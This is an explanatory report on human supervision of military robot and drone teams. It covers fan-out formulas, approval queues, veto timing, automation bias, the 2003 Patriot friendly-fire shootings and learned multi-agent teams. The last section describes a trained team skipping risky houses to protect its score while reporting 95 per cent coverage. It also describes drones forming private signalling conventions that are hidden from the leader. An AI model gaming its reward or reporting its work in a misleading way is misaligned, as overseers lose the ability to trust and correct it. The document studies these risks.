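Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, argue that predicting a team's performance requires measuring three things: how well the person deals with one robot, how well a robot does when ignored, and how well the person divides attention among the robots, which the basic formula leaves out.

In one experiment, 12 people, mostly students, used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. To pick up an object, the person had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying something on video.

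People collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, and then the number levelled off. With six or eight robots they collected only about three more objects than with two, although some of these were deeper in the maze. They also lost more robots than with two or four. The most effective team therefore had four to six robots, depending on how much a lost robot mattered. *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar pattern in the wider literature, where each added vehicle contributes less and adding more eventually makes the mission go worse.

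None of the four published methods that Crandall and Cummings tested predicted this limit consistently. The basic formula failed because neglect time changed with the size of the team. People with two robots had time to fine-tune routes, so they rarely left a robot alone for long. People with eight left each robot alone until it reached its destination. As a result, the formula predicted that people could handle more robots when the measurements came from larger teams. Predictions that included waiting time were steadier but too low, perhaps partly because of the double counting of queues.

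Neglect time therefore depends partly on the supervisor. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can manage alone from the time the person believes it can. Suppose again that a drone can manage for 50 seconds and each interaction takes 10. A distrustful leader who returns to each drone after 20 seconds has a fan-out of 20/10 + 1 = 3. An overconfident leader returns after 90 seconds. If researchers use that as the neglect time, the formula gives a fan-out of 10, although each drone has done nothing useful for 40 of those seconds.

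Perkins and colleagues found in an experiment that the two most common formulas overestimated fan-out and that their own new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports that the model was also more accurate in a different test. Distrust like that at Fort Carson could therefore keep fan-out low even after engineers had fixed the robots' faults, until the soldiers were willing to leave the robots alone.

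### Robots that depend on one another

These calculations all assume that the robots are independent, meaning that what happens to one doesn't affect how long another can manage alone. Cummings and Mitchell state this assumption, as do Crandall and Cummings. They also assume that the robots are identical, which the drones and armed ground robots in the village are not. But the independence assumption is the more serious problem, because it can't hold for a team that coordinates.

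Coordination can make the leader's job much easier. When nearby drones automatically take over for one with a low battery, the leader has one less reason to step in. If this raises the neglect time from 50 to 110 seconds, fan-out without waiting rises from 6 to 12.

It can also make each interaction longer. Suppose the leader sends drone three to the lane behind the mosque, and drones two and five move to cover the streets it left. The leader then has to check that those two haven't left gaps of their own. If a 10-second interaction becomes a 30-second one, fan-out falls to 50/30 + 1, or about 2.7. Correcting drone two could also move drone one, which may lengthen the interaction further.

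Faults can spread in the same way. For example, one ground robot may stop at a corner to let another pass, while the other is stuck with a wheel in a drain. The tablet may draw the leader's attention to the waiting robot, but ordering it to move wouldn't free the stuck one and might cause a collision. The leader has to understand how the two stops are connected, which the formula doesn't account for.

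Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, classify tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. Drawing a search area on a map takes the same effort for any number of robots. When the operator approves targets or sets routes for independent robots one at a time, doubling the number of robots doubles the effort. Effort grows even faster when the operator has to coordinate the robots by hand. For example, when two robots push a large box, moving one turns the box, so the operator has to move the other to straighten it and then return to the first.

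When an operator has to keep robots out of each other's way, the work can grow much faster than the team. Eight robots form 28 pairs that might conflict and sixteen form 120, so doubling the team more than quadruples the number of possible conflicts, though not every pair will need attention. Sycara and Lewis cite earlier experiments suggesting that this kind of control is extremely difficult even with a few robots.

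One person can launch a large swarm because software coordinates the robots. However, Sycara and Lewis point out that when group behaviour comes from robots following local rules, designers have largely fixed it in advance, and people find it difficult to influence during a mission.

### Looking at each robot or at the group

A leader who wants to know about every robot has to check each one in turn. At 5 seconds each, checking eight robots takes 40 seconds, and checking a hundred takes 8 minutes and 20 seconds. By the time the leader gets back to the first of the hundred, it could have travelled a kilometre at two metres a second. On average, the leader's information about a robot would be more than four minutes old.

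If the leader divides the hundred robots into five groups of twenty and looks only at a summary of each group, a full round takes 25 seconds, and it takes no longer if each group doubles in size. The leader also gives only one order to each group, so effort can stay nearly constant as the team grows.

But the summary contains much less about any one robot. Suppose it shows the share of robots searching normally. If one robot in a group of twenty stops, the figure falls from 100 to 95 per cent. That drop looks harmless, and the leader can't tell from it which street the robot was supposed to search. If the robot keeps moving but searches the wrong street, the figure doesn't change.

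*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports experiments in which people needed group control to handle large teams, but group control reduced how well they could observe and direct individual robots. The older formulas cannot represent this loss because they assume that a person deals with robots one at a time.

A leader can also mix the two methods. In the village, looking at the two armed robots separately and the six drones as a group would take 15 seconds, compared with 40 for looking at all eight machines separately.

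### When the team changes size

Teams gain and lose robots during a mission. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. Its 34 participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours moving across a map. In each clip, one drone vanished after two to four seconds, and participants had to report its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

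In the first of two studies, 16 people watched clips showing swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the swarm either stayed the same size between clips or changed by two drones. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones, and the size changed by up to 16 drones. The researchers compared the results after each change with those for swarms that had stayed at the new size.

Workload tended to stay raised after the swarm shrank slightly. Watching 10 drones, for example, was often more demanding for people who had just watched 12 than for people who had already been watching 10. After a small increase, workload was equal to or lower than for an unchanged swarm. Neither effect appeared when the swarm changed by eight drones or more. Accuracy changed little after small changes in swarm size, but it fell when the swarm suddenly grew by eight or more drones and improved when it shrank by that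 much.

Hunt and colleagues think that small reductions in the number of drones leave a "workload residue" and that a large change shocks people into a mental reset. Some participants described feeling panicked when the number jumped, which supports this explanation. However, the paper's formal hypothesis was that larger jumps would move workload ratings further from the baseline, and the ratings moved closer to it. A simpler possible explanation is that people barely noticed a change of two drones and gave nearly the same rating as before, which would be too high after a reduction and too low after an increase. They may have reconsidered their rating only when the change was obvious.

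The paper gives no significance tests for these patterns. The participants were online volunteers, not soldiers, and they gave the drones no orders. Hunt and colleagues also note that software could often report a missing drone automatically, so the task mainly measures how much of a swarm people can follow by eye. For a platoon leader, the most useful result is probably that accuracy dropped after a sudden increase in the number of drones. If another platoon hands over ten drones, it may be safer to take them a few at a time.

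### What people stop noticing

As a team grows, people seem to lose track of which robot needs attention before they lose the ability to handle it. In the maze experiment, interaction time was about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, so people could still handle a robot once they had selected it. But Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to estimate which robot each person should have attended to next, and people chose that robot less often as the team grew.

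Cummings and Mitchell kept the number of drones fixed and found a similar problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. Under the three-part test for meaningful oversight, the person lacked knowledge but still had authority and working controls. Noticing problems late also left less time to correct them.

A person supervising several robots may also end up supervising only one and become less aware of everything else. *Five Things You Should Know About Soldier–Robot Teaming*, by Barnes, Jentsch and colleagues, summarises a five-year research programme for the US Army. In one experiment, people could use a drone, a semi-autonomous ground robot and a ground robot that they drove by remote control. They tended to rely on one machine instead of combining the three views.

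In other experiments in the programme, people had to find targets near their own vehicle while also handling a robot. They found fewer nearby targets when the robot task was more demanding. Steering the robot by hand helped them find more targets through its camera, but they missed threats close to their own vehicle. If researchers had counted only the targets found through the camera, hand steering would have looked like an improvement.

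Cues that pointed people towards possible targets near the vehicle, including vibrations from a belt, raised correct identifications from 52 to 84 per cent. A similar cue might direct a leader to a drone in trouble. But it would work only for problems the software can detect, and the software may not detect that the team has overlooked a lane.

### Why there is no maximum number

The number of robots one person can oversee can vary widely by task, even with the same type of robot. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much human help one robot needed while it learned four tasks. The robot needed 21 seconds of help in 2,472 seconds of operation on one task, and 42 seconds in 1,365 on another, which involved a test tube. Dividing operating time by help time gives the fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person could oversee, which is about 118 for the first task and 32 for the second.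 Nobody has tested one person with that many of these robots. The paper calculates that ten would keep an operator busy for 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task, and warns that these averages put no limit on how many robots might need help at once.

Averages also hide differences between jobs. Researchers still use the formula to choose team sizes, as *FleetScape* (2026) did for an experiment with inspection drones. In its pilot sessions, replanning a drone's route took about 51 seconds, while relaunching a recharged drone took about 5. A supervisor will struggle most when several long jobs arrive together.

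Soldiers also differ in how many robots they can oversee. Barnes and colleagues report that participants with better spatial ability did better at robot tasks in all of the programme's experiments. If an army bases its limit on robots per soldier on the average soldier, some soldiers will have more than they can handle.

There may be no obvious point at which a supervisor has too many robots. Sycara and Lewis cite experiments in which performance per robot declined smoothly as the team grew, with no sudden drop at the predicted limit. A leader who goes from six drones to eight may get no warning that oversight has become worse. Any maximum therefore depends on how much someone is willing to let the supervisor miss. Hunt and colleagues also consider it impractical to set a universal swarm size.

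Regulators can still set a limit on how many robots one person controls. *GURU* (2026) notes that US civil rules allow a person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. This is a legal limit, and people can clearly supervise more than one drone in the right conditions.

The maximum number of robots one person can manage may be a bad target, even where researchers can find it. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people search for simulated bombs, 16 working alone and 32 in pairs. With six robots available, people working alone kept an average of 3.47 in use, while those in pairs used 2.19 each. The people in pairs found somewhat fewer bombs each, but the difference was not statistically significant.

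The benefit of sharing was clearer in a harder version with 14 robots. Someone playing a commander regularly asked about the area, and people in pairs each answered 42 per cent more questions than people working alone and reported 27 per cent less time pressure. A pair found only about 30 mines on average, compared with 28 for one person, partly because the remaining mines became harder to find. The second person added little to the search, but both people had more attention to spare for the commander's questions.

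## What happens when events move faster than a person can judge them?

Even a leader with two robots can be too slow if both need a decision within the same five seconds. Tempo covers both how often decisions arise and how little time each one allows. Decisions pile up when they arise too often, and if one allows too little time, its deadline passes before anyone can make it.

### How long a veto takes

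To stop a robot, the leader has to notice that something is wrong, understand it and decide what to do. The command then has to reach the robot, and the robot has to respond. A veto is useful only if all five steps are finished before the act becomes irreversible.

Suppose a ground robot is driving at two metres a second towards a courtyard gate 40 metres away when the tablet shows a warning that there are children inside. The leader has 20 seconds to respond before the robot reaches the gate.

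| Step | Leader watching the tablet | Leader talking on the radio |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the warning | 3 s | 14 s |
| Understanding it | 5 s | 5 s |
| Deciding | 2 s | 2 s |
| Sending the command | 1 s | 1 s |
| Robot stopping | 1 s | 1 s |
| Total | 12 s | 23 s |

The first leader has eight seconds to spare, but the second is three seconds too late. Deciding twice as fast would save the second leader only one second. Halving the robot's speed would double the available time to 40 seconds, enough for both leaders.

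The times in the table are invented, but noticing seems to be the step that varies most. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with four simulated drones, unnoticed problems caused far more waiting than anything else. Shifting attention also takes effort. In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson had pilots each supervise 12 simulated delivery drones and reroute some around sudden no-fly zones. The time a pilot took to send the first new route helped predict how demanding they found the task. Chandarana and colleagues think this is because that time includes shifting attention to the problem.

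A countdown on a screen can make the available time look longer than it is. In Cummings and Mitchell's most automated version, a person had 30 seconds to use a veto. If the command takes two seconds to arrive and the drone needs three to make the weapon safe, the person has only 25 seconds. Across all versions, people took an average of 81.5 seconds from selecting a drone in trouble to sending it a solution, although the paper doesn't make clear whether this is the time for each problem or a total for the session. Many of those problems required a new plan, which takes longer than pressing a veto button, so the figure doesn't show that 30 seconds is too short. But a person who has to investigate a target before vetoing an attack may need much more time than it takes to press the button.

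The last chance to intervene can also come after a weapon is fired. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that the crew of a Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, can abort a missile in flight. The crew can therefore intervene until shortly before impact.

### When approvals form a queue

If robots must ask before they act, one commander has to review all their requests. Suppose each review takes 10 seconds. Three requests a minute take up half the commander's time. At twelve a minute, the commander can review only six, so the backlog grows by six every minute. After ten minutes, 60 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait another ten minutes for its turn.

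Delays become serious well before the commander runs out of time. A simple queue model, which engineers call M/M/1, gives the average time a request waits before its review begins:

average wait = review time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

The busy share is the fraction of time the commander spends on reviews. When it is 0.5, the wait is 10 × 0.5/0.5 = 10 seconds, and when it is 0.9, the wait is 10 × 0.9/0.1 = 90 seconds.

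| Requests a minute | Busy share | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 s |
| 4.2 | 70% | 23 s |
| 4.8 | 80% | 40 s |
| 5.4 | 90% | 90 s |
| 12 | 200% | Keeps growing |

An 80 per cent increase in requests, from 3 to 5.4 a minute, makes the average wait nine times as long. At 5.4 requests a minute, which is nine-tenths of capacity, the commander is still free for six seconds a minute on average, but only when no requests are waiting.

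In the model, one person handles requests in the order they arrive, requests come independently at random times, and none expires. Its review times average 10 seconds but vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and the queue has run long enough for average waits to stabilize. If every review took exactly 10 seconds, the average waits would be half as long, at 5 and 45 seconds.

Requests from robots in a team probably don't arrive independently, as assumed, and this makes the waits longer. When a truck drives into the village, four drones may report it at once. The commander at Fort Campbell was similarly most overloaded in short bursts, as on the busy visitor day. Even an average of three requests a minute can be too many if all three arrive together and each allows 15 seconds. The second would reach the commander with only five seconds left, and the third would already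 have expired.

An established approach treats an operator's work as a queue. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as following the flow of tasks through a system. The model doesn't measure the quality of decisions, so a careless review counts the same as a careful one.

### Four ways to keep up

The most obvious remedy is to review faster, but the commander then has to give up checks such as opening a second drone's video or asking a squad whether anyone is in the house. If the commander cuts each review from ten seconds to five, 5.4 requests a minute take up 45 per cent of the commander's time instead of 90, and the average wait falls from 90 seconds to about four. There will be strong pressure to make this change because the wait falls so much.

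The commander can also approve requests in batches. If twelve requests arrive each minute and the commander reviews them in two batches of six, at 15 seconds per batch, reviews fill only half the time. But the first request in each batch has to wait about 25 seconds for the other five to arrive. More importantly, the commander no longer judges each case by itself, and may mistake a doubtful shape for a vehicle when it appears alongside five obvious ones.

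Approval in advance works like the boundary the leader drew around the village before the search. The commander might also allow the robots to force open any locked gate on the east side. The commander then judges a type of action rather than each specific action, and can't account for something nobody expected, such as a family sheltering behind one of the gates.

If the commander can veto actions instead of having to approve them, no request has to wait. But the commander still has time to examine only six of the twelve actions each minute, so the other six go ahead unexamined.

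The choice should depend on which mistake is worse. A veto makes sense for photographing roofs, but if a robot might wrongly open fire, a delay may be better. Armies also have rules about who must approve the use of weapons, so a commander can't always choose freely.

### Accepting advice under time pressure

Time pressure can affect how a person judges a request, as well as how long the request waits. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which airline pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately, because they relied on whatever stood out most instead of using all the available information.

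A busy person may also lean more on a computer's recommendation. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested this with a simulated missile strike. Sixteen people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had five minutes to match missiles to missions, either by hand or by asking an automatic planner for a solution. In one of the two sessions, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to make a new plan. The odds of using the planner were about twice as high in that session.

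The quality of people's plans did not differ significantly between the sessions. The time pressure may have been too mild to affect it, or the planner may have offset the effect. The person with the best score in the rushed session used the planner and then improved its answer by changing one pair of missiles. Other participants said afterwards that they should have used the planner but had been under too much pressure to think of it.

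Relying on a computer becomes automation bias when people rely on it more than its accuracy justifies, so that they stop checking for problems or follow advice they had the means to reject. Boussemart and colleagues could not measure this, because their planner always met the essential requirements and so was never seriously wrong. The fault-diagnosis experiment by Chen and colleagues provides better evidence, since about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Training doesn't remove the problem, as CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds that interface design contributes to it even among highly trained users such as pilots.

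In a busy operation, automation bias can be hard to detect from results. If 95 per cent of a robot team's requests are sound, a commander who approves all of them without looking is right 95 per cent of the time but stops none of the mistakes.

### Missiles and chat messages

Cummings also studied people who had to redirect cruise missiles in flight. The US Navy's Tomahawk can travel more than a thousand miles, and earlier versions could not change target after launch. A new version could, so its controllers had a job similar to a drone operator's. They supervised missiles that flew themselves and redirected one when a more urgent target appeared.

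In Cummings's *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, 42 Navy personnel redirected missiles in a simulator while superiors sent them questions through a chat window, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by 07:30. The researchers repeatedly told participants that redirecting missiles was their first priority and chat their last. Many still answered all their messages before dealing with an urgent missile.

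Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after being notified that a missile needed redirecting. Chatty people tended to score lower on a combined measure of speed and accuracy, but the correlation was −0.29, so chattiness accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation. Cummings calls this unplanned analysis exploratory. It can't show that chatting caused the low scores, since people who found the main task difficult may have preferred to answer easy questions.

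Still, the result shows a weakness in the queue model, which assumes that people take requests in order. In the simulator, they often took the easy ones first. The platoon leader in the village is tempted to do the same whenever the company commander asks for an update while a ground robot is approaching a gate. Answering the commander first feels productive, but it can use up the time the platoon leader has to veto the robot's action.

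Chen and colleagues also summarise a 2007 study by Cummings and Guerlain, in which performance began to fall once a person controlled more than 16 missiles. Participants short of time often chose a missile that was good enough instead of the best one. That can be a sensible way to save time, provided "good enough" still rules out a dangerous choice. The limit of 16 doesn't transfer directly to robots, because a missile in flight needs attention only when someone wants to change its target. Sixteen robots searching a village could need attention far more often.

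### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Their crews had very little time to decide whether a fast machine was right. The commander of a robot team would face the same problem, although Patriot was not a robot team and its software followed programmed rules.

The system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it.

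On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight towards them. The aircraft did not answer the system's electronic query, almost certainly because its identification equipment had a fault that the airmen didn't know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

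US Central Command concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and its officials blamed the failed identification equipment. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but found more causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, which made them too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of nearby aircraft. They also didn't have the codes for a second identification system that all coalition aircraft used.

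The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But waiting looked dangerous at the time, because a real missile would have kept approaching the battery.

The crew had a minute to approve or reject a single shot, but they had almost no information that the computer didn't also have, so they were poorly placed to correct it. More time would have helped mainly if it had brought new evidence, such as a change in the aircraft's path or a call to someone who knew where the Tornado was. Similarly, giving a commander extra seconds for a review helps little if the tablet shows only the robot's own conclusion.

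To add a second check before firing, commanders responded to that shooting by ordering units to keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who later led the US Army's study of the shootings, describes how this arrangement failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare for a possible engagement and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order removed the only thing stopping them from firing. A launcher fired at the false track, and the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

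According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the battery reported the supposed missile to headquarters, which also misidentified it as a missile. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair and doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. The crew could still have aborted their own missile in flight, but they had no reason to if they didn't know about the mistake.

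In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traces the shootings to decisions the Army made years earlier. Tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. The crews practised fixed drills more than judgement, and the Army taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system without question, so their automation bias came partly from their training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft.

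US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. Even a very accurate system could produce this result. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the war and estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce two false targets. Added to nine real missiles, those two would be 18 per cent of all targets. A crew could have worked with the system for years without seeing such an error and still have had good reason to check each of the few targets that appeared.

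### After a long lull

A system that rarely asks for help creates the opposite problem. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre after the war, described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The crew has to spend part of that minute working out what has been going on, so a long lull lengthens the first two steps of a veto, noticing and understanding. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert for hours while nothing happens.

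*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control of Networked Unmanned Vehicles* (Hart, 2010) found that boredom doesn't always lower performance. People supervised a simulated team of unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones, while an automatic planner did much of the work. They were distracted for most of the session and gave their full attention less of the time as the hours passed. They also kept themselves busy for much longer than the task required.

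These participants did better in some respects and worse in others than people in an earlier study with a moderate workload. Those who paid more attention performed better, especially at tracking. The best performers either concentrated intensely or stayed engaged by switching between the task and other things.

Hart's results are weaker evidence about emergencies, because performance over a whole mission can stay good even if a distracted person takes 40 seconds to notice the one event that allowed only 20. Hart also found that busier operators did better at searching and destroying but interfered with the automatic tracking.

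A commander can have too little to do and then too much in the same mission. The robots might search for fifty minutes while the commander, who can veto their actions, has nothing to decide. Then they find people in three houses and begin several actions at once.

### Is human approval a liability?

The strongest argument against human approval comes from missile defence. Suppose twelve missiles are a minute away and the crew needs ten seconds to approve each shot. Even if interception took no time, the crew could approve only six. Hawley, who criticises how the Army used Patriot, accepts that people could not cope with such an attack if they had to approve each shot or watched the system too closely. After the second shooting, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without permission. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from the war, because there is often no time to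 ask permission to shoot at a ballistic missile. Patriot fired no more missiles, and luckily Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at the units it protected.

Some fights on land are nearly as fast. The turret at Fort Bragg, for example, shot down drones within seconds. If twenty attack drones arrive together, requiring separate approval to shoot down each one could get soldiers killed.

Much of what a robot team does on land leaves time for a person to judge. A ground robot can stop before a gate, a drone can hover for a minute, and a leader can ask a squad about a house before making a decision about it. Waiting drains the drone's battery and makes a ground robot easier to hit, but these drawbacks are often small compared with shooting the wrong person. Laboratory studies can also make operations seem faster than they are. Cummings and Mitchell ran their simulation several times faster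 than real time, so that a strike that would normally take hours fitted into 30 minutes.

Setting one tempo for everything a robot team does therefore makes little sense. An army could let a turret fire automatically at incoming drones for the next ten minutes, while requiring approval for every shot at a person. The Defense Science Board similarly found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control. Hawley doubts that more control will help unless the operators are experts. The Army did add more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but as of 2017, similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the planned scenario.

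Separate rules for fast and slow decisions also depend on recognising which kind of decision has arisen. The automatic mode in April 2003 was meant for ballistic missiles, and the F/A-18 was shot down under that rule because the system had reported it as a missile. In the village, a turret with permission to shoot down attack drones might mistake drone five, flying home with a low battery, for an attack drone and fire before the leader could object.

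## Are learned robot teams harder to predict than programmed ones?

Learned robot teams are probably harder to predict than programmed ones, mainly because nobody can look up what they will do. But programmed teams also surprise people, and most of the evidence on how people cope with learned partners comes from a card game. Predictability matters because it gives a leader more time to act. For example, a leader who knows that a drone flies home when its battery is low can have someone warn a turret crew before the drone appears.

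### How a team learns

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It tries actions in a simulator, scores points and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more than usual. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several robots train together. Robot *i* has its own policy πᵢ and acts only on its own observation *o*ᵢ, so the policy formula becomes *a*ᵢ = πᵢ(*o*ᵢ).

The whole team shares one reward, *r*, at each step. Training looks for the policies with the highest average total over many simulated missions of *T* steps:

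*J* = average of (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T)

A shared reward encourages cooperation, because a drone that gives way loses nothing if its neighbour then scores. It also makes it hard to work out which robot earned the points. Many methods therefore train a second function, the critic *V*(*s*), which estimates how many points the team can still expect. The critic uses the full state of the simulation, *s*, including things that no robot can see. Training then compares the result with the estimate:

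advantage = points earned − *V*(*s*)

Training makes actions more likely if they led to a positive advantage and less likely if they led to a negative one. In operation, the robots run without the critic, and each has only its own view. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) call this arrangement centralised training with decentralised execution in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

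Suppose two drones reach a fork in the village, where a net blocks either the east or the west alley with equal probability. The front drone can see which alley is open, but it has to fly on to the school. It can either hover for a second before leaving or leave immediately. The drones can't send each other messages, and the rear drone can't see the alleys, only whether the front drone hovered. It must then enter one of the alleys. The team scores 10 points if the rear drone enters the open alley and nothing otherwise.

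Each drone has four simple policies to choose from, which makes 16 possible pairs.

| Front drone | Rear drone | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers if east is open | East after a hover, otherwise west | 10 |
| Hovers if west is open | West after a hover, otherwise east | 10 |
| Hovers if east is open | West after a hover, otherwise east | 0 |
| Hovers if west is open | East after a hover, otherwise west | 0 |
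| The other 12 pairs, in which at least one drone always does the same thing | | 5 |

At the start of training, both drones act at random and the critic's estimate is 5 points. By luck, the front drone might hover 60 per cent of the time when east is open and 40 per cent when west is open. After a hover, the east alley is open 60 per cent of the time, so entering it earns 6 points on average and entering the west alley earns 4. Training makes the rear drone a little more likely to go east after a hover. Hovering now earns more points when east is open, so the front drone does it more often, and the chance pattern becomes a rule that a hover means "east". If the luck had gone the other way, a hover would have come to mean "west", a rule that also earns full marks and that nobody wrote either.

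### Where the surprises come from

A drone that stops for a second and then flies on looks, on the leader's tablet, as if it is being cautious or has a weak radio link. Hovering is not part of the reward, but the leader could work out what it means after watching enough forks. A private convention causes worse trouble when a drone from another training run joins the team. If the new drone's convention is the reverse, the pair scores 0, less than the 5 points they would get by ignoring each other.

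Jeon and Kim (2023), in *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games*, found such mismatches between programs trained with identical settings. They separately trained 11 programs to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, and then paired them. All 55 mixed pairs scored lower than either program did with a copy of itself. One program averaged 19.58 with its copy but could not cooperate with any of the others. A replacement drone described as having the same software may therefore be a poor substitute if its policy comes from a different training run.

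A team can also earn its reward in a way that the engineers didn't intend. Suppose the team gets 1 point for each house it searches and loses 50 for a crash. The lane behind the mosque has two houses and is so narrow that entering it carries a 5 per cent risk of a crash. Searching it earns 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.5 points on average, so the team scores higher by skipping it. The engineers only meant the penalty to make the drones fly safely, but it also trained the team to leave those two houses unsearched. The team then reports that it has searched 38 of 40 houses, or 95 per cent.

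Training also prepares a team only for conditions like those in the simulator. In *Learning Cooperative Strategies for Drone Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Llanes, Williams and colleagues trained two simulated drones to reach a goal with nothing in their way, and 99 per cent of the drones succeeded. When the researchers added two pursuers, the success rate fell to 14 per cent. Training against one pursuer raised it only to 23 per cent. An order from the platoon leader can likewise put the robots in a situation they never met in training.

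Some team behaviour can't be predicted from any single robot. Someone watching only the rear drone will see it go east half the time, apparently at random. Even if they know its rule, "east after a hover", they also need to know the front drone's rule to tell whether the rear drone will enter the open alley. Larger teams are even harder to follow. Boggess and colleagues ran a trained team of nine simulated search-and-rescue robots 100 times and recorded which robot did which of seven tasks, and in what order. They got 100 different patterns, although many had a similar structure.

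### A learned team beats a programmed one

In 2026, Llanes and colleagues published a pursuit experiment that put a learned team against a programmed one. It was a joint project of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. Two evaders with learned behaviour had to reach a goal while two pursuers, which could accelerate harder, tried to catch them. The pursuers followed a guidance formula written by engineers.

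The evaders' team earned 30 points for each evader that reached the goal and 10 when the pursuers crashed into each other. It lost points if the evaders collided or left the arena. The researchers had to tune these numbers by hand, and in Sandia National Laboratories' *Teaching drones to play tag*, Llanes comments on how much of this "reward shaping" it takes to get the desired behaviour. The researchers rewarded crashes between pursuers but did not specify how to cause them. The evaders learned to make the pursuers, each chasing its own target, fly into each other. In simulation, 94 per cent of the evaders reached the goal against the harder of two pursuit formulas, compared with 79 per cent for an earlier strategy designed by hand.

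Anyone could read the pursuers' formula, yet the pursuers were the ones that crashed. Each had information only about itself and its target, and nothing in the formula kept pursuers apart. An engineer could have spotted this weakness in advance, but only by considering two pursuers and two clever targets together. An opponent can also exploit a written rule because it is dependable. The evaders seem to have done this by using climbs and dives to steer the pursuers, whose formula reacts to a target's acceleration.

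Programmed teams can also surprise people even when no enemy interferes. In one programmed tactic, the higher-numbered of two nearby drones waits. If drone one stops to film a doorway, drone two waits for it, drone three waits for drone two, and soon the whole search stops, even though every drone is obeying a rule that seemed sensible when someone wrote it.

A learned team can be harder to correct after it does something unexpected. An engineer can trace a programmed team's stalled search to one rule and add an exception. To correct a learned team that skips a lane, the engineer may have to change the reward and train the team again, without knowing what else will change. Adding robots can also change a learned team's tactics. With four drones on each side, the evaders gathered in small groups and circled the pursuers until they bunched up and collided. Only 54 per cent of these evaders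 reached the goal against the harder formula.

### From simulation to flight

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories then flew two evaders and two pursuers indoors, using drones about nine centimetres wide. Policies trained in simulation often work badly on real machines because the simulator leaves things out. Sandia mentions rotors that slow down as the battery drains, wind from neighbouring drones and small communication delays.

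Llanes and colleagues studied the real drones early in the project and improved the simulated version. The real motors were still too weak for the manoeuvres in the original simulation, so the researchers reduced the limits on how the drones could tilt and accelerate, then retrained the policy. The 94 per cent result therefore came from a different policy from the one flown on the real drones.

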